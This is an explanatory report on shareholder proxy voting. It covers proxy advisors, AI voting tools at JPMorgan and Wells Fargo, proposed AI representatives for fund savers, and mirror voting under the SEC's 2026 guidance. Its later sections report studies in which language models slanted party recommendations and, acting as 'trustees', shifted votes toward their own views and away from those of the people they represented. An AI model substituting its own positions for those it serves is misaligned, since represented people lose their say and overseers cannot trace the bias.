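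The advisor in this example has no politics of its own, and the index funds could complain but don't care enough to. A second advisor might not help them. Câmara and colleagues show that competition between advisors can leave the median investor, whose preference decides a majority vote, with advice that suits it less than before. In their model, voting results fully match what informed shareholders would choose once there are as many advisors as types of investor. A duty to vote can make the problem worse, according to *How Proxy Adviser Competition Affects the Quality of Advice*, a shorter account of the same model. A fund that would otherwise abstain may become the deciding voter, and because it follows its advisor, the advisor's policy decides the election.

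Malenko, Malenko and Spatt (2024), in *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, predict a different slant. In their model, advice is worth more when a vote is close, so the advisor slants its recommendations against the side that would otherwise probably win. Because boards usually win, the slant would often be against the board. The advisor also has an incentive to keep its research reports unbiased, so a client who reads the report is well informed, but a client whose platform simply casts the recommended vote gets only the slanted recommendation.

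Conflicts of interest can have the opposite effect, because an advisor that also sells services to the companies it judges has a reason to please their managers. Li (2018) studied an established advisor that served both companies and investors, and found that competition from a new advisor made it less favourable to management on most types of proposal, so it had probably been biased before. The Financial Economists Roundtable (2022), a group of finance academics, asked regulators to consider making advisors disclose all their other businesses.

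### Do advised votes match informed ones?

These theories disagree about the direction of the slant, and testing them requires some idea of how clients would have voted had they known more. Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, look for evidence of this in the visitor logs of EDGAR, the SEC's online database of company filings. They class a fund family as informed about a company if it downloaded the proxy statement before the meeting. They then measure how reading the filing and having an advisor each shift votes, compared with families that had no advisor and didn't download the filing. Good advice should shift votes in the same direction as reading does.

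The data cover more than 6 million votes by 155 fund families from 2004 to 2017. On nine of the ten most common types of proposal, families that had read the filing were less supportive than those that had not, by an average of 24.5 percentage points. ISS's advice shifted votes in the opposite direction from reading the filing on seven of those ten types. Glass Lewis's advice shifted votes in the same direction as reading on 54% of ballot items, and ISS's did so on 47%, where chance would give 50%.

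ISS's advice also tended to move votes toward the positions of socially responsible funds, which cast only about 5% of the votes. The model by Câmara and colleagues would predict this, but Matsusaka and Shu describe the explanation as a conjecture. They plausibly suggest that many funds may pay for advice that pushes them away from their own views because they want the voting platform and don't care much about the advice that comes with it. Shu estimated from public pension funds' records that ISS charged $69,000 on average for advice alone and $161,000 for casting votes.

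The overall figures of 47% and 54% are both close to 50%. Families that read filings are also larger and own bigger stakes than those that don't, so they might have voted differently anyway. When Matsusaka and Shu compare votes by the same family in the same year, the effect of reading is smaller, though mostly in the same direction.

Custom policies are another difficulty, because the study identifies each family's advisor but not its voting policy. Some votes that appear to go against a client's views may therefore follow rules the client wrote itself, and Hu and colleagues' data suggest that such rules are common. Matsusaka and Shu also point out that a "distorted" vote may still be good for society, for example if it leads a company to give up some profit to pollute less.

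Clients influence advisors too. Shu found that an advisor is more likely to change its recommendation, on a director or on a broad issue such as climate, when many investors have disagreed with its previous one. But a fund that lets the platform cast the default vote appears to support the policy, even if nobody at the fund has read it. The clients with the strongest views therefore probably have the most influence on how the policy changes, as in the example with 100 funds.

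### Published policies and rival advisors

Defenders of the advisors usually argue that they publish their policies, consult clients about them every year and would lose business if clients were unhappy. *Are Proxy Advisors Really a Problem* (2018) reports that investors generally deny handing over their decisions.

Publication is a safeguard because anyone who thinks a rule is foolish can read it and object. However, outsiders who read the policy still cannot predict recommendations very well. Larcker and colleagues' version of the pay-for-performance test accounted for about 14% of the variation in ISS's recommendations and 3% of the variation in Glass Lewis's. Adding other criteria raised these figures to 21% and 9%. Someone with the advisors' full formulas would have done better, but Glass Lewis in particular had published little detail.

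The Manhattan Institute, a critic of the advisors, complains that they don't disclose how they develop their guidelines or whether they have tested them. The advisors' client surveys don't fully explain the guidelines either, because advisors have a lot of discretion in turning the answers into rules, according to earlier work that Larcker and colleagues cite.

Competition does give clients a choice between two quite different policies. In the 2011 data, both advisors opposed only 22.5% of the pay plans that at least one of them opposed. But clients had little choice beyond those two, because newer firms such as Egan-Jones had failed to win a meaningful share of the market. Comparing the two policies also takes time, which many clients had hired an advisor to save.

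### Did influence drift away from owners?

The power of a single recommendation shows little sign of having grown over time, as it might have if influence were slowly drifting from owners to the policy author, which is what the argument from automated voting to AI suggests. Larcker and colleagues cite a study of executive pay plans from 1992 to 2003 in which a negative recommendation increased the votes against by 20%. Another, published in 2002, put the effect of ISS's opposition at between 14% and 21% of votes. Malenko and Shen estimated 25 percentage points for 2010 and 2011, and Shu's more recent estimate for ISS recommendations on directors is 20. These studies used different methods and looked at different kinds of vote, so there could be a modest trend that the comparison misses, but advisors clearly had a lot of influence from early on.

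The number of votes that proxy advisers could influence grew, and much of that growth came in jumps when the law changed. The SEC's 2003 rule gave investment managers a stronger reason to vote on everything, and say on pay added a new item to most companies' ballots in 2011. The average ballot grew from 6.5 items in 2003 to 9.5 in 2011. Shu found that robo-voting also became more common, especially among smaller investors and those that offer index funds.

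Small owners also probably had little influence to lose. The median institutional holding in Larcker and colleagues' sample was 0.03% of a company, and an investor that small has almost no chance of deciding a vote, with or without an advisor. Without advisors, many such investors would probably have backed management or not voted at all. If so, the advisors gained much of their influence at the expense of managers, who had benefited from the owners' inattention.

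### Choosing from someone else's menu

Pass-through voting is supposed to give fund investors more say. For ordinary savers, it usually means choosing a ready-made policy, which Hu and colleagues describe as the main way managers extend pass-through voting to them. An advisor typically writes the policies, and the fund manager decides which to offer.

A short menu leaves out most of what savers might want. If a saver can be for or against each of ten issues, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of views, and a menu of five policies offers at most five of them. A saver who wants strict votes on climate and lenient votes on executive pay may have to give up one to get the other. A policy name like "Catholic" or "ESG" also gives little idea of how the policy treats a director who sits on too many boards, which its author still has to decide.

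The manager also has influence because it chooses which policies to offer savers. A manager that handles pensions for large companies may leave out a policy that often opposes those companies' boards. The manager also decides what happens to the votes of savers who never choose a policy, who may well be the majority. If a policy's author later revises it, savers who picked the old version may get the new one without noticing.

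A saver whose views are close to one of the policies on offer has more say than when the manager decided everything. Large institutions that take back their votes often get a tailored policy, so the limited choice of policies mostly affects small savers.

### Divided authorship in AI

A saver who dislikes a ready-made policy can find out who wrote it. When an AI system casts the votes, several parties share the authorship. The model's developer trains it, which affects what the model treats as a good board. The fund, or a firm that sells it the system, writes the instructions. Another company may supply the data on directors and pay.

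Suppose the instructions are to oppose any director who is "too busy to do the job well", and the system votes for someone who sits on five boards. The data may have listed only three of those seats, the model's training may have led it to treat five as normal, or the instructions may have been too vague. The data provider, the model's developer and whoever wrote the instructions can each reasonably blame the other two.

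*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) shows how hard it can be to trace a slant even when the inputs are very simple. The study used survey answers from 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents gave their positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy on an 11-point scale, and rated how much each issue mattered to them from one to five. The study then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, recommend a party to each person.

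Atkinson and Saproza compared its choices with those of a simple formula, similar to the ones that voting-advice websites use. The formula gives each party the score

−Σ w × |x − z|

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position as judged by experts, and w is how much the issue matters to the voter. It recommends the party with the score closest to zero. For example, a party two points away from the voter on an issue of importance five loses ten points.

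Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula matched about 19% with it, and just under 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people the formula had matched with other parties on the right. Gemini recommended the far-left party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, while the formula matched 5% with it.

Much of Gemini's advice was still useful. Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70% of people. For just over half of people, Gemini chose a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% it chose a more distant one. People with little interest in politics gained the most, and they are probably most like inattentive shareholders.

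Atkinson and Saproza can only guess at the cause of the slant. The training data may have contained much more about the AfD than about smaller parties, or Gemini may have rated the main conservative party as more moderate on immigration than the experts did. It may also have given the issues its own weights. They add that developers impose values on their models and that the effect on recommendations is almost impossible to trace.

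The study tested one model on three issues, and the formula is an imperfect guide to how people should vote, so the 29% doesn't prove that Gemini was wrong. But unlike Gemini, the formula lets a critic trace any unfair advantage for a party to a specific number, such as the position the experts gave that party on immigration, and argue for changing it.

### Inspecting a policy and testing a model

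The same difference would matter for shareholder votes. An outsider can read an advisor's published rule on busy directors and check whether its recommendations follow the rule, but no one can read a rule in a model's weights this way. Publishing details of the training or showing the model's reasoning helps, but Atkinson and Saproza expect some doubt about the source of the model's answers to remain.

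In another respect, a model is easier to examine. Anyone with access to one can give it 6,000 invented companies and change one fact at a time, such as the number of board seats, to see when the vote changes. Nobody outside ISS can test its analysts this way. A company's board could use the same method to run a draft pay plan through the most common models and keep revising it until they voted for it, which would mean complying in advance with rules that nobody had written down.

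These tests only work with the same model version and instructions that the fund uses, and the fund has little reason to publish either. The tests can also reveal a slant without showing where it came from.

Getting the slant corrected may be even harder. Proxy advisors respond to investors partly because investors pay them. The developer of a general-purpose model probably earns very little from shareholder voting, so it has little incentive to fix a model that is too lenient on busy directors. A fund could correct this in its own instructions, but only if someone there had tested the system and noticed the problem.

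## AI systems that now advise on or cast votes

How much an unnoticed slant matters depends on what the investor lets the AI system do. Suppose a director sits on five boards. A system that summarises filings reports the five seats. A system that recommends votes also recommends voting against the director, and a system that casts votes submits that vote unless someone objects. A system that models individual owners estimates how a particular saver would vote on the director from what that saver has said about other matters.

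An analyst who gets a summary from an AI system still has to decide how to vote. If the system recommends a vote, the analyst only has to decide whether to disagree, and if the ballot goes out automatically, the analyst doesn't have to do anything.

JPMorgan and Wells Fargo moved away from proxy advisors in January 2026. JPMorgan built an AI tool called Proxy IQ. Wells Fargo applies its own voting policy using technology from Broadridge, which distributes and processes proxy votes. Broadridge is also developing an AI platform that extracts data from filings. The AI representatives that Fulay and colleagues propose for fund investors are still only an idea.

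| System | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broadridge's data platform | Summarises filings | In development in May 2026 |
| JPMorgan's Proxy IQ | Summarises filings, and may also recommend votes | In use |
| Wells Fargo's voting service | Casts votes under a written policy, with no confirmed use of AI | In use |
| AI representatives for fund investors | Would model what each owner wants | Proposal |

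No large investor appears to have announced that it lets an AI model cast its votes unless someone objects. Voting platforms have cast investors' votes this way for years, but by applying written rules.

### Proxy IQ at JPMorgan

J.P. Morgan Asset Management announced a tool called Proxy IQ in an internal memo, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). According to the memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, the tool "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings". Portfolio managers use the data to guide their votes.

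Accounts differ on whether Proxy IQ also recommends votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the tool will manage voting and give portfolio managers recommendations. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that it will cover every aspect of US voting. Banking Dive quotes another passage of the memo, in which the bank says that AI has removed its need for outside recommendations, but this doesn't show that the tool makes its own.

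J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (April 2026) describes a narrower role for AI, which is used to assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research. This is the firm's own and most recent account, so it probably deserves the most weight, but a manager that advertises independent judgment has a reason to play down any advice from AI.

Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), people decide the votes. A "proxy administrator" in each region is in charge of voting, together with stewardship specialists and portfolio managers. Staff can override a guideline that prescribes a vote if the administrator reviews their reasons and keeps a record. They judge executive pay, mergers, contested elections and environmental or social proposals case by case. The administrator either sends such an item to portfolio managers or decides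 that the firm's experience with similar items is enough to settle it. An AI summary could have the most influence on items that never reach a portfolio manager, because fewer people look at them.

The guidelines describe the voting process without mentioning AI or Proxy IQ. JPMorgan doesn't appear to have published which model the tool uses, how often its summaries contain errors, or how often staff override a prescribed vote.

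According to the memo, JPMorgan had "fully" eliminated its reliance on proxy advisors for US voting, but its guidelines allow several exceptions. An outside voting service decides all the votes for one family of index strategies, and may decide them for shares that only certain index portfolios hold. An outside service may also decide votes when JPMorgan has a conflict of interest. The guidelines don't name these services. A manager has the least reason to study ballots for index holdings, and some of those are still open to outside voting. JPMorgan has therefore brought voting in-house mainly for companies that its active managers chose to own, which already had the strongest claim on its attention.

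The stewardship team had 31 members at the end of 2025, and the firm voted on 100,672 proposals that year, or about 3,200 per specialist. At five minutes each, the votes would take each specialist about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than half a working year, and the team also meets with companies. More than 1,000 investment professionals can help, but most proposals can get only a brief look, so a good summary would be valuable and an error in one would be easy to miss.

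JPMorgan does much more work on a vote when the stakes are high. In 2025, for example, an activist investor tried to win four board seats at the energy company Phillips 66. JPMorgan's staff met both sides, read the filings and campaign materials, and watched recorded media appearances. They concluded that the refineries were badly run but were less convinced by the activist's plan to split up the company, so they backed two of the four nominees. One of those two won a seat. An AI tool could have gathered much of the evidence, but the staff still had to decide how to support better management without endorsing the split.

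JPMorgan's staff stopped seeing proxy advisors' recommendations in 2025, so they may miss a useful warning when an advisor opposes management. Hu and colleagues found that funds vote by hand more often in those cases. Public warnings may also become rarer, since Glass Lewis intends to stop publishing its policy guidelines in 2027, as Braswell and colleagues note. Staff can still learn of a dispute from the company, an activist or the press, but a less publicized problem might get attention only if Proxy IQ flags it.

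### Wells Fargo and Broadridge

Wells Fargo (2026) announced its service on 28 January. The bank's wealth management arm wrote a custom policy focused on clients' long-term economic interests, and Broadridge's "custom policy engine" supplies data and research and carries out the votes. In the announcement, Wells Fargo doesn't mention AI or say whether staff approve each ballot, how often they can override the policy, or what the policy is on particular issues.

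Lux and colleagues nevertheless describe both banks as moving to AI-driven platforms and put their combined assets at over $7 trillion. That figure greatly overstates how much voting has moved to AI. JPMorgan's asset management business listed only about $1.3 trillion of its $4.3 trillion under equities, and some of those shares are in foreign companies. Wells Fargo's service covers only accounts in which the bank both chooses the investments and has the right to vote. Romanek points out in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that the service doesn't cover the Wells Fargo mutual funds, which another firm, Allspring, manages and votes.

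The approach Wells Fargo has described is similar to the custom policies that many clients of ISS and Glass Lewis already use. The bank has replaced the advisor's rules with its own, but it still depends on another company's data and software. Using its own rules gives the bank more control over the policy, but doesn't necessarily make it more likely to notice a wrong vote.

Broadridge's separate AI platform extracts proxy data and organises it for investors. Lux and colleagues, who interviewed the company's head of digital products, report that the platform is 95% accurate before any human review and delivers data several weeks before ISS and Glass Lewis usually do. Broadridge makes no recommendations of its own, so it has less opportunity to favour companies that pay it for other services.

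The extra weeks could matter a great deal to a fund that now has only a few days between receiving advice and the time its ballot is submitted automatically. But if the reported 95% accuracy applies to each data point and the errors are independent, all 20 data points for a meeting would be right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Human review should catch some of the errors, but the reported figure doesn't show how many.

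### How the two banks voted in 2026

Neither bank appears to have published vote totals for the 2026 season. JPMorgan's latest report covers 2025, when the bank opposed management or abstained on about 10.5% of proposals worldwide. It voted against 15% of management's pay proposals. Its portfolio managers may vote differently, and the firm recorded split votes on 2,198 proposals, about 2% of the total.

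Market-wide figures are also weak evidence of AI's effect. Support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026 while the number of proposals fell, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). If the proposals that disappeared were the weakest, average support could have risen without any investor changing how it votes.

JPMorgan's mutual funds have to report their votes on Form N-PX, so researchers can eventually study how they voted with the new tool. The firm made this easier by changing its process in two steps. It hid proxy advisors' recommendations from its staff in 2025, but stopped using the advisors' research and data on US companies only on 1 April 2026. Its staff may still read outside research on foreign companies.

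A researcher could compare changes in JPMorgan's votes at US and foreign companies, and check whether rival managers' votes changed in the same way. A shift only in JPMorgan's US votes would suggest that the new research process mattered. But the filings would not show what Proxy IQ produced for each item, so the researcher could not tell whether staff followed it.

### Daly's case for AI agents

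Brian Daly, the SEC division head, ended his January 2026 speech on proxy voting with "a plug for artificial intelligence". He asked his audience to imagine an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, assesses them against a manager's own values and recommends votes at almost no cost. He called this "a near-term reality". Such an agent would reduce the research costs that led managers to use proxy advisors.

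Under Daly's conditions, managers would have to train their AI agents, review the output, and take account of transparency, auditability and their duties to clients. He wanted AI to support human judgment without replacing it. He was giving his own views, so the conditions are not SEC rules.

The review would cost far more than the AI. In the earlier example, the manager of a $5 billion fund with 5,000 ballot items a year earns only $500 in extra fees from voting well. AI research at five cents an item would cost $250. If an analyst's time costs a dollar a minute, the remaining $250 would pay for two-minute checks of 125 items, or one in 40. Checking all 5,000 would cost $10,000. A manager who considered only fees would therefore review a small sample, and Daly did not say how much review would be enough.

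Auditing these votes may require new kinds of records. To reconstruct a vote, an auditor would need to know the model version, the instructions and the documents the system had read. JPMorgan's guidelines require it to keep documents "created by JPMAM personnel" that were material to a voting decision. A summary written by Proxy IQ may not clearly fall under that wording, even if the summary determined the vote.

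Index fund managers now have alternatives that don't require AI. Almazora reports that the SEC's December 2026 guidance lets them stop voting or pass the decision on. If they pass it to their investors, millions of savers will face the problem that fund managers have now, with even less time and money to spend on it.

### An AI representative for every fund investor

Pass-through voting has had trouble attracting people, and only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Vanguard (2026) reports that the programme has since grown to more than half a million participants in 2026. But participants still choose a single ready-made policy, which is unlikely to suit an investor who usually supports climate measures but makes an exception for the industry they work in. Fulay and colleagues, who give this example, propose giving each saver an AI representative.

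To set up the representative, the fund would ask the investor about their background and views, including open questions about their reasons, and update the answers over time. A language model would use these answers to estimate the probability that the investor would support each proposal. The fund could use one model for everyone and give it each person's answers, or train a separate version on each person's past choices. Training might make the predictions more accurate, but a version trained only on environmental votes could predict votes on mergers poorly.

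The fund then weights each prediction by the money invested:

support = Σ vᵢ × pᵢ

where vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund and pᵢ is the predicted probability that they would vote for the proposal. Suppose a fund has three investors and holds 1,000 shares in a company facing a climate proposal.

| Investor | Invested | Share of fund (v) | Predicted support (p) | v × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $60,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
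| Ben | $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Carla | $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | $100,000 | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

The fund could vote its 1,000 shares in proportion, with 590 for the proposal and 410 against, or follow the majority and vote all 1,000 for it. Fulay and colleagues leave this choice to the fund.

They also let the fund round each prediction to a plain yes or no before adding them up. Ana then counts as a no, and Ben and Carla, who count as yes, have only 40% of the money. A fund that votes with the majority would cast all 1,000 shares against the proposal, although nobody's views have changed. Whoever chooses the rounding method is therefore making policy, even though the system is supposed to leave decisions to the investors.

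The choice between proportional and majority voting also affects how much a small investor matters. If Carla came to oppose the proposal completely, the total would fall to 0.51. That would make 80 shares switch sides under proportional voting but none under majority voting.

Investors would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct the representative. Fulay and colleagues hope the representative could eventually predict how people would vote if they had time to study the question. They acknowledge that this is harder, and that it is unclear who would be legally responsible if a representative misjudged someone's wishes.

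### Tests of AI representatives

Fulay and colleagues didn't test their system. They suggested checking its predictions against investors' actual votes on past proposals, then running pilots with fund managers. No such pilot appears to have taken place.

The closest test is *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on public policy that shares two authors with the shareholder proposal. It compared two ways for an AI to represent someone. A delegate predicts how the person would vote, while a trustee judges which vote would be better for them, even if they would choose differently.

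The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted for them on issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, where experts disagree, and on others where experts mostly agree, such as vaccination. In one version of the trustee, the model scored the short-term and long-term effects of each vote on the person and combined them:

value = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

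Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while a no vote scores 60 and 50. The trustee votes yes if α, the weight on the short-term score, is below 0.6 and no if it is above. Someone has to choose α, and a retiree and a 30-year-old might reasonably want different values.

On issues where experts disagree, trustees that emphasised the long term moved toward the position each model took when it wasn't representing anybody:

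| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own position | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The votes of Republican and low-income profiles shifted the most. On issues with an expert consensus, trustees moved toward the experts' position, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The models' own positions matched the experts' on all of these issues, so the experiment can't distinguish better judgment from a pull toward the models' own views.

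The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees had served their interests. The models are also old by late 2026. The result is still a reason for caution about letting a representative vote as an investor would after careful study. Many shareholder proposals involve disputed values, and the representatives of very different savers could all end up voting in line with one model's bias. The model's factual errors would also affect all their votes at once.

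Limiting an AI to the delegate role reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Atkinson and Saproza asked Gemini only to match German voters with a party, and its choices were still slanted.

### Would representatives give people more influence?

Fulay and colleagues accept gradual disempowerment as a general risk of AI representation, but argue that fund investors are a special case because they have so little influence to lose. Even an AI representative that is often wrong could make a fund's votes depend more on what its investors want than they do now. It might also get investors interested in voting by pointing out the few proposals that concern things they care about.

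This argument is strong when the alternative is a manager who never asks savers what they want, but weaker for savers who tell the representative nothing. People who won't pick a policy from a short menu may not sit through an interview either. A fund that wanted to include them would have to guess their views from facts such as age and income, so their votes would reflect the model's predictions about people like them.

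Oversight could also become a formality. A saver in one fund that holds 500 companies, with ten items on each ballot, would receive 5,000 explanations a year, or about 14 a day. Almost nobody would read them, so the representative would have to choose which votes to show the saver. Fulay and colleagues recognise that people might stop paying attention altogether, and want pilots to measure whether trust in the system increases or reduces engagement.

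A broader objection is that companies and governments will have AI too. Even if every person had an AI representative that served them faithfully, large organisations would probably have similar systems and could pay for more computing power. A clever individual can sometimes outwit a company today because the company relies on human thinking, but someone with a cheap model might have little chance against a company with the best one available. A company can also give thousands of agents the same goal and let them share information, while the representatives of a million savers would have to reconcile their clients' different wishes.

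Shareholder voting offers some protection, because a better model doesn't give a company more votes. But management writes most of the proposals, decides when to submit them and drafts the documents that the representatives read. It could use its stronger AI to find a version of a proposal that the representatives would accept. The formula also allocates votes by money invested rather than per person, so people without investments would have no vote, and any growth in inequality would make voting power more unequal.

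AI representatives could still help. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates as one remedy, and representatives whose owners share an aim might find each other and negotiate faster than people can. A government could go further and give every citizen an equally capable representative, then have the representatives debate under fixed rules. That would deal with unequal computing power, but it would require a government that wanted its citizens to have influence, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will have less reason to want this.

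## Whether owners can take the decision back

AI representatives would give savers a decision that fund managers have made for them for decades. The last step in the argument from automated voting to AI is that such a decision, once handed over, is hard to take back. Since 2020, American regulators, politicians, companies and investors have all tried to change who decides shareholder votes, and how far they have succeeded is a reasonable test of that claim.

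### Four ways out

Suppose a pension fund has let a proxy advisor's benchmark policy decide its votes for ten years, and its trustees no longer like the arrangement. They could replace the advisor with another firm or with software, keep the advisor but change the rules it applies, start judging contested items themselves, or stop voting.

Trustees fully take back the decision only when they judge the ballot items themselves. Changing the voting rules takes back some of it if they work out the new rules themselves, but very little if they pick a policy because its name sounds right.

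The answer also depends on who counts as the owner. When JPMorgan dropped its proxy advisors, it took decisions back from them, but it still made those decisions for the savers in its funds.

### Rules for the advisors

Much of the political effort has gone into regulating the proxy advisors. In 2020 the SEC tightened its oversight of them and required them to give companies a chance to respond to their advice. It also warned that advice could be misleading if the advisor left out its methods, sources or conflicts of interest. The SEC rescinded most of these rules in 2022, under the Biden administration. Hu and colleagues note that appeals courts have since issued conflicting rulings, so the rules' legal status is unsettled. In 2025 Texas passed its own law restricting proxy advisors, and two House committees opened investigations.

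In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against what its title calls "Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors". It told regulators to review their rules and guidance on the advisors and consider revising or withdrawing them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026) argues that the order addresses only a small part of the problem, which it attributes mainly to index funds.

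These measures may improve the advice, and a client who learns of an advisor's conflict of interest may start to check its votes. But a fund that already let the platform vote for it can continue to do so.

Glass Lewis's decision to end its benchmark recommendations affects clients more directly. It announced the change in October 2025, after Republican leaders criticised it for supporting environmental and social causes, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). ISS said it would keep advising investors who wanted its recommendations. Most funds in Glass Lewis's records already had a custom policy, so the change mainly affects the one-fifth that received only the benchmark. Those funds will need their own policy, a ready-made one or a different advisor. Little will change if they accept whatever is closest to the old benchmark, but if they study the options, they will have made a real decision about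 their votes, perhaps for the first time.

### The December 2026 guidance

In early December 2026 the SEC told investment managers that they don't have to vote. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* covers clients with "passive investment strategies", such as index funds and funds that pick shares by formula. A manager and such a client can agree that the manager will never vote, even on a merger or a contested board election. They can also agree that it will only abstain, or that it will vote only on certain matters.

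The SEC had already said in 2019 that managers need not accept the authority to vote, but few seem to have acted on it. Almazora reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule". The new guidance also says that managers who already have the authority can use pass-through voting, use mirror voting (casting a fund's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes), or combine approaches and vote only on certain items, such as mergers and contested board elections.

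All these arrangements require the client's informed consent, but an index fund manager's client is the fund, not its savers. The fund's board sets the manager's voting authority, and consent can sometimes be implicit. An index fund with a million savers could therefore stop voting without any of them choosing this. That might suit most of them, since a typical vote is worth little, but it would not return the decision to them.

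The guidance may even discourage managers from using their own judgment. A manager that keeps the vote has to investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, while abstaining and mirroring require almost no research. In a speech that week, Atkins asked managers of index funds to consider whether research and voting fit a low-cost strategy, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). He also urged managers to take more responsibility for the votes they cast and rely less on any single source of advice.

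### How mirror voting works

Suppose a company has 100 shares, 30 of them in index funds. The other 70 shares, which this example calls active, vote 40 for a proposal and 30 against, so 57% are in favour. If the index funds mirror that vote, they cast about 17 of their shares for the proposal and 13 against. The total is 57 to 43, the same result as if only the active shareholders had voted. But 70 shares have decided how all 100 are voted, so each active share now carries the weight of

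100 / 70 ≈ 1.43 shares

An activist investor with seven shares in effect has ten. So does a group of funds that together hold seven shares and all follow the same proxy advisor, which undercuts the argument that mirror voting would weaken the advisors. The effect grows as fewer active shares vote. If only 35 of the 70 took part, each would count as 1.86 shares.

The other ways for an index fund to step back can give different results. The table uses the same 40–30 vote and assumes the proposal needs a majority of the shares present, a common rule for binding shareholder proposals.

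| What the index funds do with their 30 shares | For | Against | Shares present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against, under their own policy | 40 | 60 | 100 | Fails |
| Mirror the active shares | 57 | 43 | 100 | Passes |
| Abstain | 40 | 30 | 100 | Fails |
| Stay away | 40 | 30 | 70 | Passes |

Abstaining sounds neutral, but under this rule it has the same effect as voting no.

Mirroring isn't always neutral either, because it ignores active shareholders who don't vote. *Mirroring the Market* (Atkinson and Macey, 2026) gives an extreme example in which an index fund owns 50 of a company's 100 shares and only one of the other 50 is voted, in favour of a proposal. The fund then votes all its shares in favour, and the proposal passes with 51 votes, only one of which came from an active shareholder.

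The problem can also arise in less extreme cases. A merger usually needs a majority of all the company's shares, whether or not their owners vote. Suppose 30 of the 70 active shares back a merger, ten oppose it and 30 aren't voted. That is only 43% of the active shares, so the merger would fail if they were the only shares. But if the index funds mirror the votes cast, they add three quarters of their 30 shares, or 22.5, and the merger passes with 52.5 of the 100 shares. Atkinson and Macey want index funds to adjust their method to the voting rule for each item, and sometimes to withhold their shares.

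### How often mirroring would change results

*Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) recalculates two decades of American shareholder votes under several rules. In the June 2026 draft, mirroring by index funds would have changed only 12 of 644,954 results. Always following management would have changed 1,439, and always following ISS would have changed 2,890. Hu also worked on the Glass Lewis study.

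The 12 changes are much less impressive than they look, because the draft assumes that index funds had voted in the same proportions as shareholders overall. If they had, copying the other shareholders could hardly change anything, and according to the draft, all 12 changes come from how it reallocates index fund shares that had abstained. In reality, an index fund's own policy can differ sharply from other shareholders' views, most obviously on contested items.

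The paper's online abstract describes a refined method and gives a looser estimate of fewer than half a percent of results. Half a percent of the items in the June draft would be about 3,200. If all were among the roughly 100,000 items on which a proxy advisor disagreed with management, mirroring would have changed about 3% of the disputed results. That is still a small share, but 3,200 results would be far more than 12 votes in 20 years.

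These estimates also assume that nobody else would have behaved differently. If activists and boards knew that index funds would copy the other shareholders' votes, both would have more reason to campaign for those votes.

### When index funds stay away

A shareholder meeting needs a quorum, a minimum number of shares present, to make valid decisions. The SEC cites an estimate from a September 2026 version of the mirror voting paper that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part. The June draft estimated about 10% under companies' own quorum rules, or 3.8% if every company used Delaware's minimum of one third of the shares. The sample has about 4,000 meetings a year, so 3% would mean around 120 failed meetings a year and 10% around 400.

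Shares whose holders abstain still count as present, so the SEC suggests abstaining to help companies reach a quorum. But the June draft estimates that abstention by index funds would have changed 1,996 results, 91% of them against management's wishes. So a fund that wants to stay out of company politics has no option that is harmless at every meeting.

### Who takes up pass-through voting

Of the options in the guidance, only pass-through voting gives savers themselves a choice. Vanguard's programme grew from 82,000 participants in July 2025 to 507,000 a year later, and their assets rose from $9 billion to $151.3 billion, according to Almazora.

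Eligible assets grew from $264 billion in the 2025 voting season (Vanguard, 2025) to nearly $4 trillion now, according to Vanguard. Most of that growth came from opening the programme to more funds.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 82,000 | 507,000 |
| Participating assets | $9 billion | $151.3 billion |
| Eligible assets | $264 billion | Nearly $4 trillion |
| Participating share of eligible assets | 3.4% | About 3.8% |

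About 22 million investors are now eligible for Vanguard's voting programme, but only 2.3% of them take part. In 2025 Vanguard said it was on track for participation above 10%, but that figure covers only clients who hold their funds directly with Vanguard. Investors who hold the same funds through another broker may never have heard of the programme, so low participation doesn't prove that investors don't care how their shares are voted.

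Surveys make demand look much higher. Vanguard found that 57% of investors want to take part in such programmes. But choosing a policy sensibly takes an evening of reading, which is far more effort than saying yes in a survey.

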